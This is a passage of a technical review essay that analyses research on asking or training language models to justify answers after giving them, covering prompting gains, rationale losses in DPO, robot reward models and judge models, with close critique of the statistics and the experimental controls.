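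Sin and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the depth of reasoning a task needs. Relative gains are largest on the competition problems, but the gain in points shrinks as the competitions get harder, from 4.0 on AMC 8 to 1.0 on HMMT. The high average gain on GPQA is also due in large part to two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, which gained 15.1 and 12.8 points. The other 11 models gained 2.5 points on average.

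### Small gains and consistent ones

Most of the AMC 8 scores are whole multiples of 1/268, so the test probably has 268 questions. GPT-5.4-Mini's gain of 1.12 points would then be three more correct answers. For a model that gets 20% right, the standard error of one score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 268), or 2.4 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be 3.5 points.

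They are not independent, since both prompts use the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason, and the same applies to prompts. Suppose the instruction turns f wrong answers into right ones and b right answers into wrong ones, out of n questions:

gain = (f − b) / n, with a standard error of about √(f + b) / n

Sin and colleagues report only total scores, so the values of f and b here are guesses. If f = 15 and b = 12, the gain is 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.9. If f = 19 and b = 8, the gain is 4.1 points, with the same standard error. A typical gain on AMC 8 would therefore be about two standard errors, and the smallest gains could easily be chance.

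The consistency across settings is much stronger evidence than any single gain. Of the 115 changes, 99 were improvements. If the instruction had no effect, about half should be improvements, with a standard deviation of 5.4, so 99 is nearly eight standard deviations above the expected number. This overstates the evidence, because the models answer the same questions and related models tend to make similar mistakes. But all 13 models improved on average over the nine tests, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. They come from seven families, and if each family were equally likely to gain or lose, there would be a 1 in 128 chance of all seven gaining.

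The longer prompt very probably improves direct answers, but the reason could be unrelated to justification, since any systematic difference between the two prompts would produce equally consistent results. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving the model the prompt twice, without asking for a justification, won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. Every token in the second copy can draw on the full question.

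### Asking for a summary or a confidence statement

To check whether the justification matters, Sin and colleagues replaced the request with one for a short summary or for a statement of confidence. They ran this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B. Their comparison leaves out the direct prompt, but the main results supply those scores. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

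| Requested after the answer | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.7 | 41.6 | 20.8 |
| Summary | 32.6 | 43.5 | 20.2 |
| Confidence | 34.5 | 44.4 | 21.1 |
| Justification | 35.9 | 45.3 | 21.8 |

Asking for a justification did best on all three tests, adding an average of 2.3 points to direct accuracy, compared with 1.3 for the confidence statement and 0.1 for the summary. Longer output alone therefore does not explain the gain, and Sin and colleagues see this as support for the preparation account.

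The confidence statement is a weak control, however, because the prompt asked for it "with a brief explanation", so this condition also told models to explain something. It produced more than half of the benefit. The MMLU-Pro column also depends heavily on one model. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27.5% to 37.2% when asked to justify, while the other two models gained about a point or less. Part of Llama's gain may have arisen because it did unusually badly with the direct prompt, since the summary request also raised the three-model average on this test.

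The two prompts also had different length limits for the open models, 2,048 tokens for direct answers and 4,096 for answers with justifications. This should hardly matter, because the median answer was complete after about 11 tokens under both prompts, and in at least 99.6% of cases the answer came before the justification and the software could read it. These checks cover only the ten open models, so they don't show whether Claude-Haiku-4.5, which gained 9.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard, sometimes reasoned before answering.

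Late reversals, like those Villuri and colleagues found in small judges, could also inflate the scores if the software reads the last answer. Sin and colleagues do not specify which answer it reads in the accuracy tests. Cutting off the output after the first answer, as they did when measuring speed, would show whether reversals inflate the scores.

### How far reasoning first goes beyond this

For some of the models, Sin and colleagues also measured accuracy with the thinking mode switched on. The prompt in the last column of this table is the direct one, but the model can reason out of sight before answering:

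| Model | Test | Direct | Justify afterwards | Think first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | AMC 8 | 35.1 | 37.3 | 82.8 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPQA | 38.2 | 43.6 | 57.5 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | BIG-Bench Hard | 60.9 | 70.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | AMC 8 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GPQA | 49.9 | 62.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | BIG-Bench Hard | 69.9 | 68.7 | 95.6 |

On competition mathematics, telling a model to justify its answer afterwards closes about a twentieth of the gap between answering at once and thinking first. On GPQA, it closes between a quarter and a half of the gap for these two models. Justifying afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for working through a calculation, but it may be worthwhile when the model would otherwise just answer immediately. Three of the open models still gave their final answer within a quarter of a second.

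Adding the request for a justification also helped when thinking was switched on. The three proprietary models, set to think only a little, improved on all nine tests, by 4.3 points on average. At least part of such gains has a cause other than the justification itself. When told to state its answer immediately, the older Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty on 78% of the AMC 8 problems and scored 23.5%. With "and justify your answer" added, it scored 91.8%. The request seems to have brought back the reasoning before the answer, so this result is not evidence that justifying afterwards helps.

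### Training on the justification alone

Sin and colleagues then trained the ten open models on texts that each contained a question, the correct answer and a justification, and computed the loss only on the justification. This is equivalent to letting the rationale weight λ grow without limit, which was workable because the models could already answer questions.

The training set had about 3,500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. About a third were algebra word problems and an eighth came from olympiads. The researchers removed any problems that overlapped with the tests. Each model wrote its own justifications after being shown the correct answer. The training was light, with roughly 330 steps, and used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the full network.

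The trained models beat direct answering in 82 of 90 combinations (91.11%). Most of that improvement was already there before training. These are the average gains in points for the ten models:

| Tests | Instruction, compared with direct prompt | Training, compared with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics tests | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| All nine | 2.1 | 0.8 |

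In the last three tests, training on mathematics added about a point on GPQA and almost nothing on the other two, compared with the instruction alone. Sin and colleagues present these tests as evidence that the training carries over to other subjects, because the trained models beat direct answering in 25 of 30 cases. But the untrained models, when given the instruction, had already beaten it in 24.

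Fully separating the two effects would require testing both the original and the trained models under both prompts. Sin and colleagues report results under both prompts for the original models, but only one score per test for the trained models, and they don't make clear which prompt produced it. If it was the prompt that asks for a justification, the results don't show whether a trained model keeps its gain when a user asks only for an answer.

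The three Qwen3.5 models can work with or without thinking, which raises a further doubt. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) examined three such hybrid models after further training with thinking switched off. Undoing the models' internal drift towards the thinking mode removed between 42% and 79% of their improvement. Training on justifications might cause a similar drift, and some of the gain would then come from abilities the model already used when thinking.

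### Loss on the answer made things worse

One experiment in the appendix repeats the training with three random seeds. It compares training with the loss on the justification alone to training with the loss on both the answer and the justification, for three models and three tests. Leaving the answer out of the loss gave better accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

The models trained on both the answer and the justification did worse than the untrained models with the instruction in all nine cases, and worse than the untrained models with the direct prompt in four. On GPQA, Ministral-3-14B scored 37.1% with the direct prompt, 39.8% with the instruction, 35.5% after training on both parts and 39.7% after training on the justification alone. Averaged over the nine cases, training on the justification alone scored only 0.1 points higher than the instruction, so leaving out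 the answer loss mainly kept training from lowering the scores.

Scores also vary between runs by about as much as training is supposed to add. Qwen3.5-4B scored 12.4% on AMC 10 in the main results but averaged 10.9% over three seeds, compared with 10.8% without training. The only repeated runs cover nine of the 90 combinations and none of the AMC 8 scores, where training appeared to help most, but they suggest that the 0.8-point average may not be reliable.

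The answer loss could plausibly cause harm on problems like these, because a model that cannot compute an answer in one step can lower the loss only by memorising the answer or by guessing in a way that fits the training set. But a safety judge can often tell that something is unsafe without working through any steps, so the result is a poor guide to whether a judge should train on its verdicts.

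The comparison shows that a model can do without the answer loss. It doesn't show whether adding justifications to label-only training helps, because the appendices contain no models trained on the answers alone. Wadhwa and colleagues measured that effect in their small-model experiments.

### Who should write the justifications

Sin and colleagues compared justifications from a stronger expert model with two alternatives on Mistral-Small-24B: having the model rewrite the expert's text in its own words, and having it write its own justification from the question and the correct answer. The scores are accuracies in per cent:

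| Writer | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert model | 26.5 | 36.4 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Expert, rephrased by the student | 26.2 | 38.4 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Student | 27.2 | 45.2 | 54.5 | 59.9 |

Training on the student's own justifications gave the highest score on every test. The advantage was about one point or less except on GPQA, where it was 8.8 points (39 of 445 questions) over training on the expert's justifications. The same model scored 40.2% on GPQA when it was given the instruction but not trained, so training on the expert's justifications made it worse.

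This comparison used only Mistral-Small, which had the largest gain of the ten models from training on GPQA. It gained 5.0 points over the instruction, while the others ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.3. With a different model, the expert's text might well have been as effective as the student's.

Sin and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-written justifications to their match with the model's own way of reasoning. They also note that the training loss fell faster and further with these justifications. The lower loss is weak evidence, because a model assigns high probability to text it wrote itself. A simpler possibility is that training on familiar text changes the weights less, so the model loses less of what it already knows. That would fit the small gains over the instruction and the poor results for the expert's text.

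The subject of the justifications also seems to matter. All ten models did worse on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard after training on MMLU, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, than after training on mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, nine of the ten also did worse than with the instruction alone, even though the MMLU questions were much closer to the test. A self-written justification for a factual question can only restate what the model has already learned, so training on it may add little.

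### Other models trained to explain afterwards

Training that does include the answer has given mixed results at this scale. In Wang and colleagues' navigation study, the success rate was 35.1% with actions alone, 29.0% with explanations after each action, and 41.3% with explanations as a separate task.

*R-Log* (2025) reports a better outcome for a model that analyses computer logs. Its developers put the reasoning after the answer in the training data and, in use, stopped the model once it had answered. This made it nearly five times faster than the version that reasons first, and it still clearly beat LogLM, a model that answers without reasoning. The training also included reinforcement learning, so the gain over LogLM may not come from the reasoning text. Answering first reduced accuracy most on explaining what a log means, where the model tends to miss small details that can matter,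 such as "1ms".

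## Adding reasons to preference learning

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so developers also train on preference pairs, in which a person or a model has marked one of two replies as better. Suppose an annotator prefers a reply that recommends cleaning the bathroom with baking soda to one that recommends bleach with vinegar. The mark carries at most one bit, and it would be the same if the second reply had lost for being rude or too long rather than dangerous. Just and colleagues therefore attached a written reason to each pair and added a training loss on the reason's words.

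### Direct preference optimisation

Developers originally used preference pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs directly. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert dates DPO to May 2023 and calls it a breakthrough in making such training accessible.

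DPO uses two copies of a model. The reference copy stays fixed while training changes the other. The score of a reply y to a prompt x is:

s(y) = β · log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

The score is positive if training has made the reply more likely than it was. The constant β is often about 0.1. If a is the preferred reply and b the rejected one, the model's probability for that preference is:

p(a ≻ b | x) = σ( s(a) − s(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

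The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. At the start the copies are identical, so both scores are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the baking-soda reply e² times as likely (about seven times) and the bleach reply e⁻³ times as likely (about a twentieth). The scores become 0.2 and −0.3, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47.

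A DPO model therefore judges any pair of replies without writing a verdict, since one of them will have the higher score. Its preference accuracy is how often those judgements are right. A model could improve its preference accuracy without writing better replies, or write better replies without improving its preference accuracy.

### Deriving the rationale loss

Just and colleagues start from the joint probability of the preference and the rationale r, and split it by the chain rule:

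p(a ≻ b, r | x) = p(a ≻ b | x) · p(r | x, a ≻ b)

This is the answer-first factorisation again, with the preference as the answer. Taking the negative logarithm and putting a weight λ on the second term (they write γ) gives the loss:

L = −log σ( s(a) − s(b) ) − λ · log p(r | x, a ≻ b)

The chain rule implies λ = 1, so any other value is a practical choice. To compute the second term, the researchers give the model the prompt, both replies and the preference, ask why the preferred reply is better, and measure the probability of the rationale.

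The two loss terms are computed on different texts. DPO scores each reply as a continuation of the prompt, without the other reply or the rationale in the text. The rationale loss can therefore affect the preference only through the shared weights, whereas in a judge that writes a verdict and a reason in one sequence, it could also act through attention. After training, the chatbot can answer users without writing rationales.

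The formula sums the rationale loss over tokens, so a 100-token rationale again far outweighs the preference. β also reduces the preference's effect. At the start of training with β = 0.1, a small increase in log p(a | x) lowers the loss by 0.05 times that increase. The same increase in the rationale's log-probability lowers the loss by λ times the increase, which is 40 times as much at λ = 2. If the software averaged over the 100 tokens instead, the rationale's multiplier would be 0.02, less than half of the preference's.

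### Fewer pairs and shorter replies

The experiments used two collections of preference pairs, Orca and UltraFeedback, with up to 12,000 pairs for training and 512 for testing from each. In most of them, Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with λ = 2 on rationales that the same model had written. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies and used the result as the reference model. GPT-4o then compared different models' replies to the test prompts, with the order of the two replies shuffled, and the win rates are averages over three rounds.

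On Orca, DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the fine-tuned model after 9,000 pairs. With rationales, it reached the same rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. On UltraFeedback, DPO got worse with more pairs, while the version with rationales stayed ahead. In direct comparisons, models trained with rationales on only 1,000 pairs won more often than DPO models trained on 11,000 or 12,000 pairs. With more pairs, their win rate rose above 60%.

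Rationales also helped ORPO, a related method that doesn't need a reference model. With λ = 10, the version with rationales won 55% of comparisons and plain ORPO won 43%.

The threefold reduction is in preference pairs, not in text or computation, because each pair also came with a rationale to train on. It is still useful when people have to provide the preferences but a model can write the reasons. Rationales from Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-Mini worked almost as well as those the trained model wrote itself.

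Training with rationales made replies much shorter, and slightly improved accuracy on the trivia questions in TriviaQA:

| Measure | Training pairs | DPO | DPO with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | Orca | 2,021 | 364 |
| Average reply length | UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | Orca | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback | 31.5 | 33.1 |

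The difference in length matters because GPT-4o had to choose the reply that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". The rationales often praised concision too, and all three examples of general rationales in the appendix criticise the rejected reply for including unnecessary material. So the model may have learned mainly to be brief, which the judge was told to reward. On Orca, its replies were much shorter than the preferred replies in its training examples. Those averaged 784 characters, so if the table also counts characters, the model's replies were less than half as long.

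On UltraFeedback, the shorter replies from the model trained with rationales look more like a correction of DPO's excess length. The preferred replies averaged 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124. DPO appears to have exaggerated this difference, while the model trained with rationales stayed close to the length of the preferred replies.

Brevity cannot explain all of the improvement, however. Just and colleagues also compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, using a win rate that corrects for length, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. Training with rationales achieved a higher win rate than plain DPO for both Mistral and Llama-3-8B, although the two methods produced replies of almost equal length (1,750 and 1,759 for Mistral, 1,627 and 1,632 for Llama).

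The TriviaQA gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points are much weaker evidence. Just and colleagues interpret them as reduced hallucination, but the test counts exact matches, so a model that answers briefly could score better without knowing more.

Another missing comparison is DPO with an added ordinary language-model loss on the preferred reply, −log p(a | x), and no rationales. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so it can fall while both replies become less likely, and the model may then write worse text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes adding this language-model loss as a common remedy. The rationale loss is also an ordinary language-model loss and may help for the same reason. The comparison would show how much of the gain depends on having reasons at all.

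### A tenfold change in the weight makes little difference

The appendix reports a sweep over λ. These are win rates in per cent against plain DPO on Orca:

| Model | Rationales | λ = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | General | 62 | 61 | 63 | 61 | 62 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Detailed | 64 | 66 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | General | 55 | 62 | 57 | 55 | 57 | 56 |
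| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Detailed | 56 | 56 | 57 | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | General | 58 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 55 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Detailed | 48 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

With 512 comparisons, the standard error of one win rate is about 2.2 points, so most differences within a row could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than λ. Zephyr, which had already gone through preference training, gained nothing from detailed rationales.

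Similar results across values of λ could mean that the method is robust, or that one loss term dominated at every value tested. If the software sums the loss over tokens as the formula does, the rationale loss greatly outweighs the preference loss even at λ = 1. Adam's rescaling would then make the updates nearly the same at λ = 1 and λ = 10. Testing λ = 0.1 or 0.01 would have been more informative.

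Another appendix table, on the number of passes through the data, shows win rates against DPO after one pass of 76% with general rationales and 74% with detailed ones. In the sweep, both win rates are 57% at λ = 2, apparently for the same model and data, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. This gap is larger than any difference between weights in the sweep, so the size of the advantage over DPO remains quite uncertain.

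### General, irrelevant and reversed reasons

Just and colleagues asked the model for either a general rationale, which was a high-level reason without details, or a detailed one that was as specific as possible. Training on general rationales reached a high win rate with fewer pairs, although after 3,000 pairs both versions won more than 57% of comparisons with DPO. They suggest that general reasons share features, such as clarity and directness, that carry over easily from one example to the next.

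The feature account does not easily explain that result, because a model learns less about its input from a stock reason. But if the model mainly learns to be brief and stick to the question, frequent repetition may help.

Some of the reasons were also wrong. For a question about which organs secrete hormones, the model wrote a general rationale criticizing the rejected reply for excessive detail, and a detailed rationale criticizing the same reply for failing to specify any hormones. These criticisms can hardly both be right. The model had been told which reply won before it wrote either rationale, and it evidently produced a justification for that reply each time.

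Just and colleagues then tested two ways of corrupting the rationales. In the first test, they shuffled the detailed rationales so that each pair had one written for a different pair. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales, and lost 99%. In the second, they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, and the model trained on these won 10% and lost 87%.

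Training on shuffled rationales made the model far worse than training without any rationales, so the experiment doesn't settle whether extra text helps regardless of its content. Against the model trained on detailed rationales, plain DPO wins up to 43% of comparisons in the sweep, or up to 26% in the table on passes. If irrelevant rationales were merely useless, the model trained on them should have won about as often, but it won less than 1% of the time.

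The training probably damaged the model's writing. The model had learned to write unrelated text after a prompt and two replies, and this may well have spread to its ordinary replies. Similarly, shuffled words did little harm to Wadhwa and colleagues' student models unless the models had to write them before the answer. A chatbot is judged on its whole reply, so training that disturbs its writing will directly affect its win rate.

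Its judgement may have suffered much less. An experimenter could check this without any new text by scoring the 512 held-out pairs with each model and counting how often the preferred reply gets the higher score. Just and colleagues don't report this figure for any of their models, so their experiments don't show whether even the correct rationales improved preference accuracy. A weight of 2 may also be far too large for shuffled rationales.

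The reversed rationales are more informative about the effect of content. They were fluent and concerned the right pair, so a general loss of coherence is a less likely explanation. A model trained to explain that a concise reply won because it rambled may well learn to ramble, which GPT-4o would penalise. The meaning of the reasons evidently influenced what the model wrote.

### A theorem about a different learner

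Just and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rationales should save data. Let S be the prompt and its two replies, Z the preference, R the rationale and θ the trained weights. One learner predicts Z from S alone, and the other predicts Z from S and R. The theorem bounds the gap between each learner's average loss on n training pairs and its expected loss on new pairs:

without rationale: gap ≤ √( (2c²/n) · [ I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z) ] )

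with rationale: gap ≤ √( (2c²/n) · [ I(θ; Z) + δ + η₁ ] )

Here c measures how widely the loss varies, and I(θ; Z) is the information in the weights about the labels. I(θ; S | Z) is the information in the weights about the prompts and replies beyond what the labels provide, including anything memorised. With rationales, I(θ; S | Z) is replaced by two quantities, η₁ and δ, which the theorem assumes are small. η₁ is an upper limit on H(R | Z), the uncertainty about the rationale given the label. δ is an upper limit on I(θ; S | Z, R), the information in the weights about the prompts and replies beyond what the labels and rationales provide.

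The proof uses standard results, but the second learner receives the rationale as an input when it predicts the preference, whereas the loss trains the model to predict the rationale from the preference. A learner given "The first reply is better because it is shorter" can copy the answer from the text, but the trained chatbot never receives such text. The theorem better describes Hase and Bansal's RoBERTa, which could look up explanations before it answered.

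The bound also favours the wrong rationales. If the label completely determines the rationale, as when the text is always "The first reply is better" or "The second reply is better", η₁ is zero and the bound is as tight as possible, but the rationale teaches the model nothing about the replies. A rationale that names toxic gas raises η₁, because the label alone doesn't reveal that the problem was gas. The theorem treats this information as irrelevant, although a model might need it to judge the next pair.

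For realistic rationales, η₁ is large. The proof uses the information the weights contain about the whole training set, so η₁ has to cover the uncertainty in all n rationales together. If each rationale has h units of uncertainty, η₁ is at least n · h. Dividing by n leaves at least h, however many pairs there are. Suppose h is 50 in natural units, a modest figure for a text of 100 tokens. The bound is then at least √(2 · 50) · c, or 10c, which barely constrains a loss whose typical variation is c.

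The theorem's saving also depends heavily on the assumption about δ, which is that weights trained with rationales hold little extra information about the prompts and replies. Just and colleagues partly justify this assumption and leave a full justification to an analysis of particular training methods. The assumption is plausible for a learner that can read the answer off the rationale, but a chatbot that has to choose between replies without a rationale needs to learn about the replies themselves.

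A companion result measures how much a rationale reveals about the preference when the replies are known, I(Z; R | S). If people split evenly on a pair, a rationale that always supports the true preference provides one bit, and one that supports it 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits. If 90% of people agree, even one that always supports the true preference provides only 0.47 bits. So reasons should be most useful on close calls. But a writer who has seen the label will always support it, which makes the rationale perfectly informative by this measure even if what it says is false, as at least one of the two rationales about hormones must be.

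The theory does support the claim that a learner may need fewer examples if it will always have a trustworthy hint when it makes its choice and the hint adds little beyond the choice itself. But the bounds only limit the gap between training and test performance, and a small gap doesn't imply good performance, since a learner that guesses at random has no gap. Just and colleagues cite the faster progress with general rationales as support for the theorem, but training that repeatedly taught the model to be brief would produce the same result. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty's analysis fits this kind of training better, because their learner sees the reasoning only during training.

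### The revision and work on robots

A revised version of the paper, titled *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*, has a more cautious abstract. It still reports faster learning, but it claims only that rationales "can achieve" better final performance, and it no longer mentions verbosity or hallucination.

Some later work trains reward models to write their reasons, including *RationalRewards* (2026) for generated images and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) for text. Two studies of simulated robots use methods closer to an auxiliary loss on reasons, and both report preference accuracy.

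In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 6,000 pairs of robot movements from three tasks. Each pair came with a reason for the preference, such as keeping a firm grip. A formula decided each preference, and a program drew the reason from the formula's parts, giving more weight to those that favoured the preferred movement. These reasons are therefore more trustworthy than explanations from a language model given only the label.

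One version added a plain auxiliary loss, which trained the model to score the preferred movement higher on the stated reason as well as overall. Hwang and colleagues also designed two versions of a stricter method. It splits the model's representation of a movement into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, then trains the matching part to explain the preference by itself. In all versions, the model needs the reasons only during training. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly, averaged over three runs:

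| Reward model | Three training tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 78.1 | 54.7 |
| Plain auxiliary loss | 80.6 | 55.3 |
| Split, remainder must be equal | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| Split, remainder must matter less | 79.1 | 62.7 |

The plain loss gained 2.5 points on the training tasks, all from one task where the other model did little better than guessing. It made almost no difference on the new task, where the stricter methods did better. This suggests that how training uses a reason can matter more than whether it has one. In a separate experiment that changed the colours of objects, the plain loss raised average accuracy over four tasks from 70.5% to 88.9% with images as input, but lowered it from 86.4% to 85.0% with numerical input.

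Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a comparison that the language-model experiments lack. Annotators compared 350 pairs of routes for a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A small network learned the preferences, with a loss on the ticked reasons at λ = 0.2. Other versions had a simple regulariser, which penalises large scores and sudden changes in score, either in place of the reasons or alongside them. The vehicle then learned to drive using the network's scores in addition to its ordinary rewards, with the scores weighted at 0.1 or 0.2:

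| Training of the reward model | Routes completed, % (0.1 / 0.2) | Chosen by blind raters, % (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 / 65.0 | 33.1 / 23.1 |
| With reasons | 73.3 / 68.3 | 65.4 / 66.6 |
| With regulariser | 75.0 / 81.7 | 68.3 / 81.8 |
| With both | 78.3 / 73.3 | 67.2 / 80.0 |

Adding reasons improved results considerably over preferences alone, especially the three raters' scores. But the regulariser, which uses no information about why anyone preferred a route, did at least as well on both ratings and completion rate. Combining it with reasons didn't improve the ratings, and it raised the completion rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. The vehicle did keep further from obstacles when the reward model had both, so the reasons may have had a benefit that ratings and completion rate don't capture.

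The result may not hold for language models, because ticked boxes carry much less information than sentences and the network had a single hidden layer. Nayak and colleagues plot the reward models' accuracy on held-out preferences, but they had only 35 comparisons for this test, so each one changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points.

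## Judge models: score first or reasons first

The reward models for robots output only numbers. A language model that works as a judge can also write, so its developer has to choose whether the score comes before or after the reasons. Scoring first takes less compute, but a score that comes after the reasons can draw on them.

Developers have mostly put the reasons first. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) describes this as the typical way to train a judge, and cites a 2023 study by Chiang and Lee as showing that judges can do worse without reasoning. In 2024, some reward models for chatbots also began writing reasons first. Critique-out-loud, from Ankner and colleagues, writes a critique of a reply before computing a score. The generative verifiers of Zhang and colleagues are asked whether a solution is correct, and the score is the probability that they answer "Yes". One version writes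 out its reasoning before it answers.

### Training on scores with explanations

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a judge that probably gives its score first. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations on how natural, comprehensive and on-topic the replies are. One version was trained on only the scores, and the other on the scores with written explanations. The six datasets included chats with language models, customers' questions about Amazon products, and film dialogue. Each provided 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing.

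The paper doesn't state whether the score or the explanation comes first, but it refers to label-explanation pairs and computes the test loss on the scores alone. Both suggest the score comes first. The paper also doesn't mention a weight on the explanation, so the length of the text presumably sets λ, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Other models produced nearly all of the target scores. Three of them rated every conversation under four prompts, and Shah and colleagues averaged the 12 ratings. One of the three then merged the 12 explanations into one. On most of the tests, a lower error therefore means the judge imitates these models better. The exception is a set of 500 expert-rated conversations. It includes only those on which two experts independently agreed about all three qualities, so it probably has few borderline cases.

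The researchers trained a judge on each dataset and on a mixture of all six, then tested every judge on all six datasets and the expert-rated set. That gives 49 comparisons for each quality. The errors in the table are average squared differences from the experts' ratings, over the seven judges:

| Quality | Comparisons where explanations lowered the error | Where they raised it | Error on expert-rated set, scores only | Error on expert-rated set, with explanations |
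|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 45 | 3 | 0.0183 | 0.0141 |
| Comprehensiveness | 49 | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.0155 |
| Staying on topic | 47 | 2 | 0.0214 | 0.0153 |

The scores probably run from 0 to 1, since the targets are averages of ratings on four-point and five-point scales. If so, an error of 0.018 means a typical miss of about half a point on a five-point scale.

Shah and colleagues report better test loss with explanations in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. When each judge rated the kind of conversation it trained on, explanations also lowered squared error in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was naturalness on CoQA, a set of conversational questions and answers, where squared error was unchanged and average absolute error was slightly higher with explanations (0.0945 compared with 0.0888).

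All five increases in squared error came when a judge rated a dataset it had not trained on. For naturalness, the judge trained on Chatbot Arena conversations did slightly worse on the Amazon questions and on film dialogue when it trained with explanations. The judge trained on preferred chatbot replies from a set about helpfulness and harmlessness also did worse on film dialogue, where its error rose from 0.0176 to 0.0226. The paper's discussion of naturalness mentions only this film dialogue result. But explanations usually helped judges rate new datasets, sometimes by a lot. For one judge trained on film dialogue, explanations cut the error on the Amazon questions from 0.0385 to 0.0162.

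The expert-rated set provides the best evidence that the explanations improved the judges' verdicts and not just their imitation of other models. Explanations helped in all 21 comparisons on this set, and the average error fell by 23%, 14% and 29% for the three qualities. Strangely, 38 of the 42 trained judges were closer to the experts than the averaged model ratings were, although the judges had learned from ratings of that kind. Training may have evened out mistakes in those ratings, or the two sets of errors may have been computed differently. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the size of any single gain is uncertain.

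The judges trained only on scores began to overfit after one pass through the data: their test loss rose, while that of the judges trained with explanations stayed level. This looks like regularisation, but the errors in the table come from judges trained for only one pass, so stopping early didn't remove the advantage of explanations, at least at the one learning rate Shah and colleagues used for both versions.

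Results were similar whether the judge was trained on explanations that justified the score, explanations that described how confident the writer was in it, or both. Short explanations worked nearly as well as long ones, with most of the benefit coming from the first 25 to 50 words out of 150. Shah and colleagues point out that the explanations tend to open with an overall assessment, so their first words may contain most of what the judge needs. But shortening an explanation also lowers the effective λ, which might make up for some of the lost content.

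### Random words in place of explanations

Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words, using the mixed dataset and the naturalness ratings. Some of these words came from a dictionary. Others came from the real explanations, either from all of them or only from those for conversations with the same score. They left out common words such as "the". The table averages the squared error over the seven test sets:

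| Text added to the score in training | Average error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from any explanation | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations with the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanation | 0.0124 | 100% |

These results make it very likely that the score came first. Wadhwa and colleagues' small models collapsed when they had to write shuffled words before answering. A judge that had to write 150 random words before its score would probably have collapsed too, but these judges improved.

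Random words from any explanation contain no information about the conversation or its score. Words matched to the score reveal only the correct score, which the judge already has in its context when it trains on them. The feature account therefore predicts no gain from either. The preparation account doesn't predict one either, because the judge cannot work out random words in advance. About half of the benefit still remained, which is the strongest evidence so far for regularisation.

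A judge can never predict which random word comes next, so the loss on random words stays high and keeps affecting the weights throughout training. A model could soon learn to predict words similar in meaning to the answer, which may explain the earlier finding that 15 such words had no effect on small models.

However, dictionary words are at least as hard to predict and helped much less, so unpredictability cannot be all that matters. The words in real explanations name qualities that the ratings depend on, such as repetition or a robotic tone. Training on these words, even in random order, might make the network's representations of those qualities easier to use. Alternatively, dictionary words may produce a larger loss and disturb the network more at the same λ.

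A judge trained only on scores at a lower learning rate would be a useful comparison. Random words add noise to the gradients, which makes the Adam-type optimiser used here take smaller steps to fit the scores. A lower learning rate might therefore give some of the gain without any extra text.

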